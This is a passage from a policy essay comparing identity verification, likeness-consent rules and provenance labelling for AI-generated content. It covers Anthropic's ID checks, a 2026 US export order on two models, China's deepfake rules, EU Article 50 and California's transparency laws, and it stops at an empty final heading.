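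A new privacy policy covering these checks took effect on 8 July. Anthropic states in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that the changes apply only to its consumer plans and that it may ask users to confirm their age or identity. It is less clear how many users it will ask. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). The company had flagged these users' accounts for possible violations but had not banned them, and the check gave the users a way to appeal.

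The company's help page describes a much broader policy, under which a prompt may appear when someone uses certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The Miami Herald also pointed out this mismatch. The two accounts could both be accurate if Shihipar was describing what the company did at the time and the company reserves the right to do more. But under the rule he described, someone with a clean record would never see the prompt, while under the help page's rule they might see it at any time. By August, Anthropic had extended verification to organisations, asking for a legal name, an address and a business registration number, as well as a document from the person acting for them.

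An identity document also reveals more than a name. In October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) covered complaints from Russian passport holders who lost their accounts after verifying. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Nobody has established that nationality caused the suspensions, and Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. But a user who submits a passport to resolve a question about their behaviour also discloses their citizenship, and can't easily find out whether it affected the decision.

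### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 based only on citizenship. Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model.

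The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says only that this was necessary to ensure compliance, and does not name anything the company was unable to verify. According to the Free Press Journal's report of a later announcement, Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to apply it selectively in that time.

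Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and said it had asked only a few users for documents. Even checking everyone would often have failed to establish citizenship, because Anthropic's check accepts driving licences, and an ordinary American licence doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen. Internet addresses wouldn't have identified everyone the order covered either, because it included foreigners living in the United States, whom the 2021 cloud order would have treated as US persons.

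Many users also weren't Anthropic's direct customers. Greenberg Traurig points out that other companies had built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee might use Fable 5 through a sales or coding tool without opening a Claude account. Only the employer would know that person's nationality.

Access returned because the government changed its mind about the model. The order had followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic argued that the flaws the method found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5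 access* that Mythos 5 went back first to a group of US organisations under a separate approval. The department then lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July without ever having to sort its users by nationality.

In this episode, the early return of Mythos 5 best supports risk-based checks. Officials could approve a short list of organisations in about two weeks, whereas nobody could have verified the citizenship of every Fable 5 user in an evening. The rest of the episode shows the danger of basing an access rule on information that providers don't have, because they then have to check everyone or shut everyone out.

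The dates don't support a connection between the order and the new identity policy, which took effect less than four weeks later. Anthropic's document checks started in April, and Wallstreetcn reports that the company emailed users about the new policy on 10 June, two days before the order. Shihipar also said that the policy was unrelated to the release of Fable or Mythos.

### When an age check becomes an identity check

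The GUARD Act, a bill before the US Congress, raises a similar problem with age. As described in Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, the bill would ban minors from using AI companions, meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or therapy. That target is fairly narrow, but the bill would require everyone who uses almost any AI chatbot to have an account and prove their age. Companies would freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age.

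Under the bill, ticking a box or typing a birth date would not be enough to prove a user's age. A company could ask for a government document or use another commercially reasonable method that reliably separates adults from minors. That could include an age estimate like Anthropic's, which needs no document, but a company facing penalties for mistakes may prefer to ask for a passport, and would then hold an identity document linked to an account. The bill tries to limit the privacy risk by requiring companies to collect as little data as they can, keep it only as long as reasonably necessary and not pass it on.

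Critics doubt that this is enough. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future for Free Speech objected that it burdens the speech of adults as well as minors. Supporters reply that chatbots are already harming children and that companies have had their chance to address the harm voluntarily. They may well be right about the harm, but that doesn't explain why someone asking an ordinary chatbot for a recipe should have to prove their age. The bill would be much closer to the risk-based position if it required the check only for companion chatbots.

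The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, but Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) recorded no vote by either full chamber as of 3 August. The House has passed a different package, the KIDS Act, whose chatbot provisions cover what companies must disclose to minors. In early August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some on chatbots. Kimery (2026), in *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill*, judged that their future was uncertain because of differences with the House.

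### Whether a threshold stays put

The main objection to risk-based checks is that they don't stay limited for long. *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), a law firm's alert on that year's cloud order, warned that the order could expand the government's ability to track internet users. AI companies' own checks have also spread. OpenAI first checked organisations using its advanced models, then began predicting the age of ChatGPT users, and by June 2026 a user had posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for a document and a live video. Wallstreetcn quotes Anthropic as saying that verification may widen further as AI agents take on more complex tasks.

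Identity checks can spread beyond high-risk uses for ordinary reasons. Once a company has paid for the software and the contract, checking another group of users costs little. After an incident, a manager will find it hard to explain why the person responsible never had to show identification, while nobody gets blamed for users who left because they were asked for it. A fixed threshold can also come to cover more cases. The $10,000 limit for reporting cash transactions did not change for half a century, so inflation brought transactions of ever smaller real value within the rule. Egan and Heim expected the computation used in training to double every six to twelve months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier in October 2023 would now be 8 to 64 times below the frontier and would cover many developers whose work is far from the most advanced.

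Egan and Heim reply that the threshold should be reviewed regularly and moved in either direction if needed. More efficient training might justify lowering it, because a dangerous model would then need less computation. Better defences against misuse might justify raising it. Defenders of the approach can add that some widening of the checks is reasonable because models have become more capable, and that even a much wider check covers fewer people than China's does.

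The reply works fairly well for computing power. The threshold would be a public number, providers would measure usage from their bills, and developers who thought the threshold had become too low could argue for a higher one. It works much less well for triggers that companies set themselves. Anthropic can quickly change its help page, and people outside the company can't see which signals lead to an identity check or how many users are asked for one. A law could partly address this by listing the permitted triggers, requiring companies to publish how many people they check, and requiring the legislature to approve any new trigger. Legislative approval may be a limited safeguard, however, because legislators themselves proposed checking everyone in the GUARD Act.

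## The case for requiring the depicted person's consent

The finance chief in the invented case has no account with the voice-cloning service. Checking passports might eventually identify the fraudster, but the service would still have copied the finance chief's voice without consent. Supporters of a consent rule would therefore ban anyone from generating a recognisable copy of a real person's face or voice without that person's agreement, even if the maker has registered and the copy carries a label.

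The argument is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Labelling one lets viewers know that the events never happened, but the video still humiliates the person in it. Under a consent rule, a court can find the video wrongful without asking whether it fooled anyone. The depicted person also knows whether they agreed, without needing a detector or a provider's logs. And people who use AI to write essays or draw imaginary people could stay anonymous.

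### Article 14 relies on the user

Providers can easily meet the consent duty in Article 14 of China's Deep Synthesis Provisions. They only have to prompt users of face and voice editing tools to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's "independent consent", in the translation that AGORA reprints, or "separate consent" in other translations. This means agreement to the particular use, so a broad clause in an earlier contract wouldn't count. Technical supporters, the firms that supply the underlying tools, must also prompt users.

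Article 14 does not require the provider to ask for a signed form, contact the depicted person or turn away a user who ignores the prompt, so the finance chief would hear nothing and the fraudster could click past the notice. The prompt may still remind an honest user to ask a colleague before cloning their voice, and it makes it harder for a dishonest user to claim ignorance later.

Article 14's wording may also leave a gap. It covers "editing" faces and voices, while Article 15, which requires security assessments, covers "generating or editing" them. A company that produces entirely new speech from a half-minute sample could therefore argue that it is generating a voice, not editing one, and that Article 14 doesn't apply. Regulators might well reject that argument.

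The gap has mattered less since China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on 7 September 2026. They bar people from using AI to create or distribute recognisable replicas of others, including cloned voices, without consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Users can be liable if they deliberately prompt a system to produce infringing content, as can providers who are notified of such content and fail to act in time. A person facing serious and irreversible harm can ask for an injunction without waiting for the full case.

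These rights are much stronger than a prompt, but the depicted person has to find the clip before using any of them. The finance chief would probably hear about it from a lender, and by then the share price would be falling.

### The draft rules on digital humans

In April 2026 the CAC proposed a firmer version of the consent duty in draft measures on "digital virtual humans". These are virtual figures that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice, behaviour or a personality. Either software or a performer wearing motion-capture equipment can control them.

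The draft would require separate consent before anyone used a person's sensitive personal information to build a virtual human, and a parent or guardian's consent for a child under 14. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) reports that if the person withdraws consent, the personal information must be deleted, nobody may keep it in any form, and the virtual human is cancelled "unless otherwise agreed". The draft also regulates the use of dead people's likenesses and protects well-known pen names, stage names and screen names, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun.

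The exception for other agreements could remove much of the right to withdraw. A company that has paid for an actor's digital double wants to keep using it, and can write that into the contract. Huang Chunlin's *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers by a lawyer at the firm Huiye, says this tension between lasting licences and withdrawal needs the most attention. Huang advises companies to settle in advance how long the permission lasts, how they will delete the data and what happens to old footage. Huang also warns that an ordinary endorsement contract doesn't give a brand the right to build a digital copy of the celebrity.

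Providers would have to check identities only after discovering illegal activity on their services, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). Their response would have to include "dynamic identity verification", warnings and termination of the service. Where the risk is significant, they would also have to deregister the virtual human. The fine would be 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a violation, and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for violations that endanger people's lives and health with harmful results. A large platform would hardly notice the top fine, about $30,000, though suspension of the service would hurt.

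The draft might not cover the finance chief's clip, because a forty-second voice recording does not simulate anyone's appearance. It would more clearly cover a fake video call.

The CAC closed its consultation on 6 May 2026 and had not finalised the measures by August. On 5 August, in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, Chen Bing (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, urged officials to bring them into effect soon. Chen praised the draft for putting final responsibility on whoever actually controls the virtual human.

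### Faces for 50 yuan

China's boom in AI-made short dramas shows the risks of letting people sell consent to the use of their faces. The Beijing News (新京报) investigation *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026) found people selling licences to use their faces from 50 yuan (about $7), including minors. In November, 钛媒体's *300 元卖掉你的脸，下一秒就成为 AI 短剧主角* described people who sold their likeness for 300 yuan and then had no say over where it was used.

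Such a seller has formally consented, which would satisfy a rule that requires only consent. A better rule would also depend on what the person agreed to. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, does this for some work contracts. Under it, a clause that lets a digital replica replace a person's own work is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. California's SB 1142 addresses revocation and record-keeping, which matter just as much to someone who regrets selling the use of their face.

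Other producers don't pay for the voices and faces they use. In March 2026 more than 20 voice actors at a well-known Chinese dubbing company issued a joint statement forbidding anyone to train AI on their voices without permission, as Legal Daily's *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (2026) reports. Viewers of some popular AI dramas complain that the male lead seems to have a particular star's features blended into his face.

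A consent rule is hard to apply to blended faces because someone has to decide whose face it is. If a character looks a little like four actors, it isn't obvious that any of them had to agree. The scholars in 南方都市报's *明星频繁“被AI撞脸”，学界建议：以动态思维厘清数字人格权利分配* (2026) disagree with simply applying older portrait law to AI. One proposes first working out who creates the value in a digital likeness, then deciding how much of that value and which rights each party should get. That might suit a dispute between a star and a studio, but it offers little to someone whose face a stranger has put into a sexual video.

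### Schemes in which the person enrols

A right to refuse is of little use to people who don't know that someone has copied them. Some companies and charities therefore let people register themselves in advance, or a particular image, so that software can search for copies.

| Scheme | What the person hands over | Who checks it | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's likeness detection | A government identity document and a short selfie video | YouTube | A list of videos that appear to show their face, and a way to request removal |
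| The likeness feature in OpenAI's Sora app (closed) | A short video and voice recording made in the app | OpenAI | A choice of who could generate videos of them, and sight of those videos |
| StopNCII | A hash of an intimate image, computed on their own device | Nobody checks identity; participating companies review the matches | Help in blocking the image on those companies' services |

YouTube opened its tool in October 2025 to members of its Partner Program, the creators who earn money from their channels. Much like the system that finds copyrighted music, the tool scans uploaded videos, but it compares the faces in them with the enrolled creator's. It shows the creator the matches, some of which may be genuine footage. The creator can ask for removal, but YouTube decides, based partly on factors such as whether the video is parody. At launch the tool did not check for cloned voices,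 so it would have missed the finance chief's clip even if the finance chief had been enrolled.

Sora, OpenAI's video app, launched in September 2025 with an opt-in feature called cameos. Users recorded themselves speaking and moving their head in the app, then chose who could put them in a video: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could withdraw permission later. This is about as close as a commercial service has come to requiring the depicted person's consent, since the generator was supposed to block a living person's likeness without their permission.

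The detection company Reality Defender said it got past the check on the recording within a day of launch, using deepfakes of well-known people built from public footage. An impostor who passes the check is worse than an ordinary forger, because the system then treats the impostor's permission as the victim's. China's draft would ban using digital humans to evade face or voice recognition, according to Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*, but a ban will not stop someone who is already committing fraud.

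After Cameo, a company that sells celebrity video messages, sued over the feature's name, OpenAI renamed it "characters". In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app. The permissions people had set in Sora did not apply in any other video generator.

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, helps people who fear that others will share intimate images of them, including synthetic ones. The user selects the image on their own phone or computer, which calculates a hash and sends only that. Unlike the hash in a C2PA record, this hash stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Participating companies compare the hash with uploads and check any match against their own rules. The comparison can fail if someone heavily crops or edits the image, and the user must have a copy of it.

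### Giving a face to protect a face

To use YouTube's tool, someone who fears misuse of their face has to give a large company a scan of it and a passport or driving licence, while the person who made the deepfake may have uploaded it under an invented name. The company can turn the scan into a face template, and nobody can change their face after a leak as they would a password.

Defenders reply that software can't look for a face without something to compare it with. They say the identity document also protects the person, because without it a stalker could enrol a victim's photograph and get a list of every video in which the victim appears. Enrolment is voluntary, and a creator with hundreds of hours of video online has already shown their face to anyone who wants to copy it. Since a few photographs or a short recording are enough for a convincing replica, the scan gives a forger very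 little new material.

I think this reply works for celebrities, executives and full-time creators, and much less well for private people.

A teenager or a nurse with a locked social media account would have to give YouTube a face that forgers can't easily find. They would also have to enrol separately on every other platform that offers such a tool, because YouTube's search covers only YouTube. After CNBC reported in December 2025 that experts feared Google could train AI on the enrolment videos, YouTube said it had never used creators' biometric data that way. That is reassuring about the past, but anyone who enrols still depends on the company's future policy.

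StopNCII avoids most of the problem because it searches for copies of a known picture without recognising the person in it, so it can't find a new fake. If an abusive former partner kept generating new images, the victim would have to obtain and hash each one.

### Rights that need no enrolment

People can have a legal right to their likeness without registering or supplying a face template, and they have to come forward only when their likeness has been misused. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act works this way for intimate images, real or synthetic. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, which needs a signature, contact details and enough information to find the image, but no face scan. The Act covers only intimate images, so it doesn't apply to a fake earnings warning.

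Denmark's government proposed a much broader rule in 2025, through an amendment to its copyright law. It would let anyone, famous or not, object when others publish a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last 50 years after death. Satire and parody would remain lawful in most cases. The government sent the bill out for consultation in July 2025 and planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026.

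The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would create a similar federal right over digital replicas. Licences would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses, and those granted by living adults could last no more than ten years. After a valid notice, a platform would have to take down the replica and use a digital fingerprint to remove matching copies. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

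The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that platforms would filter lawful speech in response, and that the bill would let a claimant obtain a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous uploader. Supporters can fairly answer that the right is of little use to a victim who can't find anyone to sue. But the subpoena means that a consent rule, which seemed to let users stay anonymous, requires identifying them whenever the victim wants compensation. If the platform never asked for a name, the subpoena may produce only an email address.

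People who never enrol can still use these rights, but they have to discover the deepfake themselves, and many will not. A fake may circulate in a private group chat, in a language the person doesn't read, or on a site that ignores notices. Someone without an identity document can't join a scheme that requires one. Someone who resembles a blended face may not be able to show that it is theirs.

Some fakes depict no real person whose consent could be required. The AI-generated picture of a child under rubble after the Tibet earthquake may not show a real child, and Xu's invented story about a gambling star used neither a face nor a voice. A consent rule also does not protect the audience when the depicted person consents. A finance chief could authorise a clone of their own voice and use it to lie to lenders.

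## The case for labelling content without naming its maker

Supporters of public labels start from the audience's interest in knowing that content is AI-generated. Lenders who hear a clone of a finance chief's voice, for example, have their own reason to want to know that it is a clone, whoever made it and whether or not the finance chief agreed. Supporters argue that a mark on the content can serve this interest without a register of people.

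Until recently a recording was fairly good evidence that something had happened, because a convincing fake took skill and money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of one of the state's labelling bills, begins by noting that AI has made fakes drastically cheaper and easier to produce. People now need another way to tell real recordings from fakes, and a register of users doesn't help them do that because they can't consult it.

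Josh Becker, a state senator who co-wrote California's law, has called provenance data a "nutrition list", as Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports. The comparison suits the argument quite well because a packet of biscuits shows the ingredients and the manufacturer, but the shop doesn't record who buys it.

A label also gives officials no special power, because they see the same mark as everyone else. They can't use it against political offenders, as they can use China's identity records. Labels leave satirists and whistleblowers as anonymous as before. Supporters accept that police and courts will sometimes need a name, but want them to look for it case by case, after something has gone wrong.

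### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 50* sets out its seven paragraphs in full. The two most important are 50(2), which makes providers mark content so that machines can recognise it, and 50(4), which makes deployers tell people about it.

Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find that obvious. In non-binding guidelines of 20 July 2026, the Commission applied this duty to AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the Code of Practice, notes that an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If the fraudster sent an agent to phone lenders in the finance chief's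 voice, the agent would have to name the fraudster. So the EU sometimes expects an AI system to name the person it acts for, but in conversation rather than in a label on a file.

The marking duty in Article 50(2) applies to sound, images, video and text. Providers must use technical solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and may take cost and the state of the art into account. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged, or to systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Under the guidelines, removing background noise counts as standard editing, but producing realistic speech in a particular person's voice does not.

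Article 50(3) requires deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits to inform the people exposed to those systems. It has little to do with labelling content.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated sound, image or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The guidelines interpret "existing" broadly, and a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can qualify, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The picture of a child under rubble after the Tibet earthquake could therefore need a label in Europe even if it shows no real child. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, deployers need only disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

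Under the same paragraph, deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote or altered it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A spell-check doesn't count as review, and Orrick adds that the identity and contact details of the responsible person must be public. A publisher that has the text reviewed can therefore name a responsible person instead of labelling it. Under China's exception for unlabelled output, by contrast, the record that replaces the label stays with the provider.

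Article 50(5) requires a clear notice no later than a person's first exposure to the content, so a notice that appears only in the end credits is too late. Article 50(6) leaves other legal duties in place. Article 50(7) lets the Commission write binding common rules if it finds the industry code inadequate.

The largest gap concerns private people. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media falls outside the Act. A person who regularly earns money from such activity counts as a professional and therefore as a deployer. Taken literally, this requires a career fraudster to label deepfakes but exempts someone who fakes a neighbour's voice once out of spite.

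Platforms that only spread other people's content are not deployers either. The EU's Digital Services Act separately lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one step very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but this is much weaker than China's requirement that platforms check uploads.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules mainly where one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, or where the system is built into a very large platform or search engine.

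The only delay was for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026, who had until 2 December to add the marks required by Article 50(2). Providers launching systems from 2 August onwards had to comply at once, as did deployers publishing deepfakes.

### The code, the icon and the signatories

The Code of Practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026 specifies which kind of mark a voice-cloning company should use, which Article 50 doesn't. In July the Commission and the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member countries, judged the code adequate. A signatory can point to the code when a regulator asks how it complies, although that isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in its own way and can expect more questions.

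The code normally calls for two layers of marks because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements, as Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Signatories must also, where feasible, preserve metadata marks in files that users feed into their systems. If the fraudster ran the cloned clip through a second company's audio tool, that tool should keep the first company's mark.

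The code also encourages signatories to add richer metadata, but without privacy-sensitive information. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, quotes an exception for information that is strictly necessary or that a user requests, which must comply with data protection law. The code encourages signatories to store this information separately from the AI mark, so deleting someone's name would leave the mark intact.

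A mark helps the public only if people can read it. Signatories must therefore offer a detection tool, free to nearly everyone, that explains its results in plain terms and shows whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or something else. Someone checking a clip now has to try one provider's tool after another. Signatories must fix this by 2 February 2027, for example with a signpost in the content that shows which tool to use. Detection is less reliable for plain text, so providers may for now restrict text detection tools to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and fact-checkers.

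Deployers get a free icon that shows the letters "AI" alone, or with "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member countries, the versions with words were significantly clearer. Deployers must label content, but they don't have to use the icon. Under the code, an audio deepfake should begin with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language, with reminders in long or live recordings. Under the Chinese standard, four tones at the end would be enough.

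By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning. The companies not on the list include ElevenLabs, probably the best-known voice-cloning company, xAI and the image generator Midjourney. Article 50 still binds them if they operate in the EU, and companies that haven't signed may still mark their content. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) mentions that ElevenLabs is one of the companies working with Google on Google's watermark, SynthID.

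### California's line between the system and the person

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. AB 853 later postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's rules begin, and added duties for platforms and camera makers. Two definitions in AB 853 are the plainest legal statement of the case for labels without names.

In the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), *system provenance data* is information about the type of device, system or service that made the content, or about the content's authenticity, that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. *Personal provenance data* contains personal information, or unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. Each large provider had to offer a free detection tool that showed system provenance data but not personal provenance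 data.

Even if the cloned clip's metadata contained the user's email address and laptop serial number, the tool would show only the company's name, the software version and the note that AI created the sound.

SB 1000, in force since 30 September 2026, removed the term "personal provenance data" from the law but kept a simpler version of the ban. The tool, now called a disclosure verification tool, may not show any personal information it finds in the content. California's privacy law defines personal information broadly enough to include many device and online identifiers, so the email address and the serial number would still be hidden. The new ban may be stricter, because it drops the old definition's exception for anything inside a digital signature, which could include a signer's name.

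The tool may show a person's name or other personal information if they expressly agree, after a notice warns them that nobody can withdraw it from copies already in circulation.

SB 1000 also contains a clause that appears to go much further than labelling. As CalMatters reproduces it, a provider may not make access to its generative AI system depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Nothing in the chapter requires a passport, so the clause, read literally, would stop AI companies from demanding identity documents in California, and perhaps from demanding an email address or a payment card. A court may well read it more narrowly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) listed the clause among "various minor adjustments", a description that does not fit a ban on identity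 checks. Even so, the clause's wording is in direct tension with the checks that Anthropic and OpenAI now run.

The same law, SB 1000, deleted SB 942's requirement that providers offer users an optional explicit (visible) label. Becker justified this to the committee by saying that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, when neither may be true. California now relies on the implicit label, which must also show whether the system created the content or altered it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that the law no longer applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

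From January, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect standard provenance data in posts, tell users when it is available and name the AI system involved. Platforms may not knowingly remove the data. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and camera makers.

| Date | European Union | California |
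|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies | SB 942 starts |
| 30 September 2026 | | SB 1000 rewrites it |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty reaches systems already on the market before August | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must show provenance data |
| 2 February 2027 | Code signatories' detection tools must work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | New cameras, phones and recorders must mark recordings by default |

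### A name as an optional extra

Most of these marks will probably follow the C2PA standard, whose design makes the creator's name a separate component. Here is a much simplified record for the cloned clip, with an invented company:

```
Tool:        VoiceCo Studio 4.1
Action:      created
Source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
Clip hash:   9f2c...e1
Signed by:   VoiceCo Ltd
```

"trainedAlgorithmicMedia" is the standard term for content that an AI model generated. The signature is the company's, and no line refers to the user.

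Software can add a name by inserting an identity assertion, a format designed by a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. The assertion lists the parts of the record that the named person vouches for, which must include the link to the clip itself. A credential holder then signs it. This might be a newspaper with its own certificate, or a service that has checked the person's identity document or social media accounts. Because the assertion points to one clip, nobody can move it to another.

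The standard also lets someone who makes a new version of a file redact a statement from the earlier record. The earlier signature remains valid because the company signed a hash of the statement, not the statement itself. The new record shows that something was removed, but not what it was.

The design's neutrality is both a strength and a limit. A government could require the identity assertion for everyone with very little new engineering. Pressure to name the maker could also come from the market. If newspapers, brands and celebrities all sign their content, audiences may begin to distrust anonymous work, much as Becker feared they would trust unlabelled work.

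### Where the trail stops

If the voice-cloning service operates in the EU and follows the code, it adds signed metadata and a watermark to the finance chief's clip. The fraudster posts the clip without the spoken disclaimer. A lender who has doubts runs it through the service's detection tool, which reports that the service generated it. That is enough for the lender to decide not to call in the loan.

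The police can learn only the company's name. Article 50 doesn't require the company to keep the logs the police would need to identify the user, and the code makes those logs optional.

Content can be traced slightly further under California's law, because the mark must contain a unique identifier. But the identifier leads at most to an entry in the company's database, which the law doesn't require the company to keep. Unlike Chinese law, it also doesn't require the company to know who its users are.

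System provenance data must be information that nobody can reasonably associate with a user. A provider with logs can link the identifier to a user, although a listener can't. SB 1000 doesn't settle whether the test applies to listeners or providers. If it applies to providers, the tool may have to hide the identifier from the public, and a victim would have to ask the provider or a court to read it.

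### Notice in Korea, names for victims in India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is close to pure labelling. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using AI, and must label the output. Output that is hard to tell from reality needs a clear notice, with more latitude for artistic works. These duties apply to AI businesses, not to ordinary people who post what they made with AI. The maximum fine for failing to tell users is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

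India's amended IT rules, in force since 20 February 2026, combine labelling with provisions for naming users. Services that generate synthetic content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the service's system, not the user. The largest social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic uploads.

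The rules also require these services to warn users that misuse can lead to removal of the content, suspension of the account and, where the complainant is the victim, disclosure of the user's identity to the complainant in accordance with the law. An Indian finance chief would therefore have a basis for asking the cloning service who made the clip, which neither the EU nor the Californian labelling rules provide. It is less clear whether the service could answer without a court order. The amendment also doesn't require services to verify users, so the identity they disclose may be only an email address and a phone number.

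Several American states are following California. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists new laws in Utah on the provenance of digital content and in Washington on informing users about AI content.

### Labels as compelled speech

A mandatory label makes people say something they might prefer not to say. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects against compelled speech as well as censorship, so American labelling laws face a challenge that European ones mostly don't.

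The leading case for labels is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services to disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. The Court held that a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this rule to a notice about state-funded abortions that California required from pregnancy centres. The following year, a federal appeals court blocked San Francisco's health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks, mainly because the warning had to fill a fifth of the advertisement.

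A deepfake case followed in 2024, after Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris and Elon Musk shared it. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label. The label's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, so in Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and held it unconstitutional in August 2025. He also struck down AB 2655, a companion law on platforms, but did so because it conflicted with federal protection for websites that host other people's posts.

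Mendez's October order left in force, at that stage, the requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only content, which matters for the cloned clip. A few words at the start of a recording burden the speaker much less than a caption that covers the picture.

These rulings make a large label on political satire very hard to defend in the United States. They are much less of a threat to what remains of California's AI Transparency Act. The company that built the tool adds the mark, which people see only if they look for it, and the mark states a fact about which system made the file. A challenger could still argue for a stricter test because *Zauderer* concerned advertising, whereas the mark also goes into poems set to music and political cartoons. The platforms' notices, which are visible, may be challenged next year. The industry seems fairly comfortable so far. No organisation had registered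 opposition when the Assembly committee considered SB 1000 in June.

American law is much more hostile to compulsory names. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a woman to put her name on leaflets she had handed out unsigned against a school tax. A state law requiring creators to put their names on AI-generated political content would conflict directly with that decision. Leaving the name off therefore protects the user and also protects the labelling requirement from that legal challenge.

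### Does the maker get away with it?

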